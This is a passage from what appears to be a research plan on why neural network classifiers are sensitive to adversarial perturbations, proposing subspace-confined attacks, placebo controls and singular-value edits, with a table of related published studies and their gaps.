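| The shortest successful perturbation differs between networks by the same factor in every subspace | Points to margins |
| The comparison changes greatly under the placebo | No conclusion about dominant directions |

To show that the dominant directions are necessary for the sensitivity, or that they are sufficient, we need evidence from both an attack confined to chosen directions and a change to the singular values. The attack alone could succeed because the top directions happen to coincide with features that the classifier uses heavily. Repeating the attack in a control subspace, made of the k directions along which real inputs vary most, would help to separate this explanation from an effect of the dominant directions themselves. Changing the singular values alone could reduce the sensitivity by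 shrinking the network's response to everything.

### What researchers have already done

| Step | Closest published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure spectra, Jacobians and margins | Barsbey and colleagues measured spectra, alignment and local sensitivity | Margins |
| Confine the attack | Johnson and Rim removed sensitive directions and random ones | Singular directions of the weights; a new attack in each subspace |
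| Lower the top singular values | Goldblum and colleagues capped them during further training | Equal-energy controls; graded steps |
| Exchange singular values | Jin and colleagues restored singular values and vectors separately | Different spectra; attacks |
| Apply a placebo | Mason-Williams and colleagues rescaled and reset layers | Attacks |
| Retrain and attack again | Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned pruned networks | Edits to singular values |

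None of these studies combined the steps on the same networks. The first three steps would take little compute on Barsbey and colleagues' digit classifiers, which have only one hidden layer.
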